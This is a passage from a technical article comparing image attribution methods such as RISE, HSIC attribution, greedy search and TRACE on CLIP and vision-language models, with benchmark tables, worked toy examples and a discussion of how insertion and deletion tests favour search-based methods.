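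Gu and colleagues, who introduced TRACE and CoPAIR, give a fuller comparison on CLIP with a ResNet-101 encoder. "Highest" in the table is the highest score reached while inserting regions. It comes from photographs on which the model had failed. A good method should find regions in them that raise the score of the right answer.

| Method | Insertion, correct images | Deletion, correct images | Highest, failed images |
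|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.450 | 0.111 | 0.247 |
| HSIC attribution | 0.434 | 0.116 | 0.211 |
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.210 | 0.189 |
| IGOS++ | 0.259 | 0.193 | 0.187 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 0.050 | 0.466 |
| Greedy search | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.548 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 0.556 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.560 |

RISE is again the best of the methods that don't search, but only slightly ahead of HSIC attribution. On failed images, the best search method scores more than twice as high as RISE. On CLIP ViT-L/14, Gu and colleagues report insertion scores of 0.8431 for greedy search and 0.8679 for TRACE followed by greedy search.

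The two studies rank the methods in broadly the same order but report different scores. On CLIP with ResNet-101, RISE's insertion score is 0.403 in one study and 0.450 in the other, and the plain gradient's is 0.154 in one and 0.339 in the other. As with the ImageNet results above, only scores from the same study are comparable.

### HSIC attribution and Grad-ECLIP

HSIC attribution uses random masks, as RISE does, but summarises the scores with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. RISE compares the mean score when a cell is visible with the mean score when it is hidden, while HSIC compares the whole distributions of scores.

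Suppose a model returns 0.5 whenever a cell is hidden, but 0.1 or 0.9 equally often when the cell is visible, depending on the rest of the image. The mean score is 0.5 in both cases, so RISE gives the cell no contrast. HSIC gives it a positive value because hiding the cell changes the distribution of scores.

The cost is that HSIC has no sign. If it compared only the means, it would be proportional to

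$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2,$$

which is the same for a cell that raises the score by 0.2 and a cell that lowers it by 0.2. Ranking both cells near the top would hurt an insertion test, since inserting the harmful cell early lowers the curve. This may be why HSIC attribution trails RISE on insertion, but it doesn't explain the slightly better deletion scores in *Less is More*.

Grad-ECLIP is a white-box method that combines gradients with feature maps from CLIP's image encoder. It took 0.046 seconds per photograph, about 44 times faster than RISE with 500 masks. Its scores were similar to RISE's, so it is a sensible first choice for anyone who has CLIP's weights and wants maps for many photographs. RISE is still useful as a check because it doesn't use gradients or feature maps.

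### How greedy search works

Greedy search ranks regions by adding them one at a time. In the toy image above, which has two cow halves (A and B) and two grass cells, it first scores each cell alone. A and B each score 0.3 and each grass cell scores 0.1, so it picks A. It then tries adding each remaining cell to A. Adding B gives 0.9 and adding a grass cell gives 0.3, so it picks B. It continues until it has ranked all four cells.

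This took 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 evaluations. For $n$ regions the total is $n(n+1)/2$, which grows with the square of $n$. With 64 regions, it is 2,080.

Showing regions alone can miss the evidence. If the model recognises the cow only when both halves are visible, every cell scores 0.1 alone, so the scores give no basis for starting the search with the cow. Removing cells from the complete image would locate the cow in this case, because the score drops sharply when either half is removed. But removal fails when either half is enough for recognition, because the remaining half keeps the score high.

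Many searches therefore add the score with only the chosen regions visible (sufficiency) to the drop in score when only those regions are missing (necessity). With this sum, the search finds the cow in both cases. Each candidate takes two forward passes, so a search over 64 regions takes about 4,160 passes, close to the 4,080 that Gu and colleagues report for greedy search on CLIP.

However, the sum is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. When either half is enough, half A has high sufficiency and low necessity, and these values swap when the model needs both halves. This search therefore has the same limitation as RISE unless its user looks at the two quantities separately.

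LIMA uses a weighted version of this sum. Its main term, with a weight of 20, is the similarity between the visible regions and the text. The necessity term has a weight of 5, and terms for confidence and diversity have weights of 0.05 and 0.01. LIMA also ranks regions from the most important and least important ends at the same time, which reduces the passes for 49 regions from 2,500 to 1,660.

PhaseWin saves more model passes by not rescoring every region at every step. It scores all the remaining regions once, accepts the best one, and discards those whose gain is below a fixed fraction of the best region's gain. It then compares only a small group of strong candidates before starting another full scan. With fixed settings, the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than to its square.

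None of these searches is certain to find the best order. Researchers have often supported them by citing a classical theorem, which guarantees that greedy search comes close to the best set when each added item brings diminishing returns. *PhaseWin* shows that the sum of sufficiency and necessity cannot have diminishing returns unless the regions' effects simply add up, so the support for greedy search is mainly empirical.

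### TRACE: random masks that learn from their scores

TRACE is the rival closest to RISE, since it also begins with random masks. But it looks for one small set of regions with a high score instead of averaging over all the masks. Its standard settings on CLIP divide the image into 64 regions and look for the best eight:

1. Draw 32 random masks that each show exactly eight regions.
2. Score every masked image with one forward pass.
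3. Keep the seven masks with the highest scores.
4. Raise the weight of regions that appear often in those seven masks and lower the weight of the others.
5. Draw 32 new masks using the new weights, and repeat for five rounds in total.
6. Return the best mask seen in any round.

This takes at most 160 passes. RISE draws every mask from the same distribution, so its last mask is no better targeted than its first, whereas TRACE quickly starts to favor regions that appear in its best masks. With the published settings, after one round, a region that appears in six of the seven best masks is about 100 times as likely to be drawn first as one that appears in none.

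TRACE's speed creates a risk of overlooking regions that matter. A region with no effect on the score has a 39% chance of being left out of all seven masks, and a region that matters only alongside one particular other region could be left out in the same way. TRACE keeps a small chance of drawing such regions later, but it may not recover them in the remaining rounds.

A user who needs a full ranking can start greedy search from TRACE's mask. On 100 photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, this raised the insertion score from 0.839 to 0.872 and reduced the passes from about 4,110 to 3,730. The choice of starting regions matters, since starting from eight random regions lowered the score to about 0.826.

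It is less clear how much the shifting weights contribute. These are the insertion scores for different versions of TRACE followed by greedy search on the same photographs:

| Rounds × masks per round | Total masks | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 32 | 0.846 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 0.841 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 0.854 |
| 3 × 32 | 96 | 0.863 |
| 5 × 32 | 160 | 0.872 |
| 8 × 32 | 256 | 0.873 |

With a single round, the weights never affect a draw, so that version takes the best of 32 random masks. It beats greedy search alone and does slightly better than five rounds of eight masks. The improvement from 32 to 160 masks could come from the shifting weights or from having more masks. Testing 160 masks drawn with equal weights would separate these two effects. Gu and colleagues calculate that shifting the weights raises the chance of finding a near-best mask from 55% to 88%, but they assume that 0.5%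 of masks are near-best and that each round raises the odds by half.

The selected regions also depend on how many the user asks for. The best four regions in an eight-region mask overlapped with a separately chosen four-region mask by only 43% on average, even though the two settings had almost the same insertion scores (0.872 and 0.868). Many photographs apparently contain several small sets of regions that work about equally well. A TRACE mask shows one set that is enough for the prediction, but other regions may be just as important.

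### How much of the lead comes from the test?

A search that maximises the score of the visible regions at each step directly optimises for the insertion score, often using the same model and fill as the evaluation. *PhaseWin* calls search-based attribution "closely aligned with insertion/deletion faithfulness evaluation". RISE estimates a different quantity, so it can score lower even when its map contains no errors.

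Suppose a photograph shows two sheep and a barn. The target score is 0.1 with everything hidden. Showing one or both sheep adds 0.5, and showing the barn adds 0.2. At $p=0.5$, the difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is 0.25 for each sheep and 0.2 for the barn, so an exact RISE map ranks both sheep above the barn. A search for the highest visible score instead picks one sheep, then the barn, then the other sheep.

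| Order | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep, sheep, barn (RISE) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Sheep, barn, sheep (search) | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The search scores better on insertion because it skips the redundant sheep, but RISE scores better on deletion because the model's score stays high until both sheep are gone. The results for CLIP with ResNet-101 show a similar trade-off. TRACE and CoPAIR, which choose their starting regions by sufficiency alone, have better insertion scores than greedy search but worse deletion scores, at more than 0.07 compared with 0.046.

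This can't explain the whole gap, since greedy search also clearly beats RISE on deletion. But deletion is close to the necessity term in the search, so it isn't an independent test either. *Less is More* also reports μFidelity, for which higher scores are better. This metric hides sets of pixels and measures how well the resulting drops in the model's score correlate with the importance the map gives those pixels.

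| Model | RISE | HSIC attribution | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L | 0.324 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 0.336 | 0.437 | 0.383 |
| ImageBind | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.355 |
| LanguageBind | 0.276 | 0.413 | 0.410 |

LIMA's large lead over RISE almost disappears on two of the four models, and HSIC attribution has the best score on the other two. The test is biased towards methods that estimate average effects over many masks, as RISE and HSIC attribution do. Chen and colleagues also warn that the test may not fully capture a map's quality, because a network's output need not be a sum of separate effects. Still, the result suggests that search is much better at finding an efficient order than at estimating how much each part matters.

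The results of search methods also depend on the regions they use. When LIMA used regions from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, instead of superpixels, its insertion score on CLIP ViT-L fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.715, and its deletion score doubled to 0.191, worse than RISE's 0.162. The same change made LIMA's deletion scores worse than RISE's on ImageBind and LanguageBind. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to regions that were too large.

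### Measuring pairs of regions

A pairwise interaction shows whether two regions repeat each other or work together, which neither an order nor a map of averages can show. For cells A and B, it is the score with both visible, minus the score with only A, minus the score with only B, plus the score with neither. The two cow models have identical RISE contrasts, but their interactions have opposite signs. For the model that recognises the cow from either half, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. For the model that needs both halves, it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8.

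FIxLIP, described above, estimates such interactions for CLIP. The comparisons in this section do not include it. Its main output is the interactions rather than a saliency map, so an insertion score would leave out much of what it is designed to show.

The masks and scores from a RISE run can also be used to estimate the interaction between two cells, without new forward passes. At $p=0.5$, about a quarter of the masks show both cells, a quarter show neither, a quarter show only the first, and a quarter show only the second. The estimate compares the average scores of these four groups. Because each group has only a quarter of the masks, the estimate's standard error is about twice that of $\mu_1-\mu_0$, and the same precision takes four times as many masks. A 7 by 7 grid also has 1,176 pairs, so some will look strong by chance. The estimate is therefore more practical for checking a few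 pairs chosen in advance than for mapping all of them.

### POPE and RePOPE

POPE asks generative models whether a particular object is in a picture, and RePOPE is a version with corrected labels. Gu and colleagues tested their methods on both, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The target score was the probability of the first token of the answer. They followed the procedure of EAGLE, an earlier method that adapts greedy search to generated text by looking for regions that support chosen tokens. These are the POPE results:

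| Method | Forward passes (Qwen / LLaVA) | Qwen insertion | Qwen deletion | LLaVA insertion | LLaVA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | – | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.774 |
| IGOS++ | – | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.788 | 0.759 |
| TRACE only | 164 / 164 | 0.891 | 0.685 | 0.886 | 0.705 |
| PhaseWin | 2,239 / 1,543 | 0.925 | 0.416 | 0.909 | 0.525 |
| Greedy search | 4,148 / 4,255 | 0.931 | 0.371 | 0.915 | 0.484 |
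| TRACE, then greedy | 3,984 / 4,102 | 0.935 | 0.367 | 0.917 | 0.469 |

The POPE and RePOPE tables omit RISE, which matters because the two methods that don't search, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, are weak baselines here. Their insertion and deletion scores are nearly equal, as they would be for a random order if both tests use the same fill. This is also true on RePOPE, where LLaVA-CAM scored 0.375 for insertion and 0.392 for deletion on Qwen. Beating these two methods shows that search works on these models, but not that it beats a good random-mask method.

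The gains from a better search are also small. On POPE, TRACE followed by greedy search beat greedy search alone by 0.005 on Qwen and 0.001 on LLaVA. On RePOPE, greedy search alone had a slightly higher insertion score on Qwen (0.806 against 0.805), while the combination scored higher on LLaVA (0.786 against 0.768).

RePOPE also tests whether hiding most of the picture can correct a wrong answer. TRACE selected ten regions per picture, and showing only those regions corrected 255 of Qwen's 270 errors (94.4%) and 288 of LLaVA's 300 (96.0%). IGOS++ corrected 72.6% of Qwen's errors and 70.3% of LLaVA's, even though it could try a series of masks for each picture. Greedy search, which could also try a series of masks, corrected about 99% on both models but took more than 4,000 passes, compared with about 165 for TRACE.

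These rates are good evidence that TRACE finds effective masks with few passes, but weaker evidence about why the model made the error. TRACE picks the mask that gives the corrected answer the highest probability, and the test then checks for that same answer. For a yes-or-no question about an object that isn't there, hiding most of the image may also make "no" more likely regardless of which regions remain. The many failures of IGOS++ suggest that not every mask corrects the answer. Testing random ten-region masks would show how much of the success comes from hiding the rest of the image.

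Adding RISE to these tests would require no new access to the models. It could use the same first-token probability and about 4,000 masks, which would match the number of passes in greedy search. At the speed of TRACE's RePOPE runs (15.8 seconds per question on Qwen and 22.3 on LLaVA), a RISE map would take about six minutes on Qwen and nine on LLaVA.

Such a comparison should subtract the mean score first, as described above. The near-random orders in the POPE table suggest that the answer's probability averages about 0.77 as regions are removed, so count noise in the original formula could hide real differences between regions.
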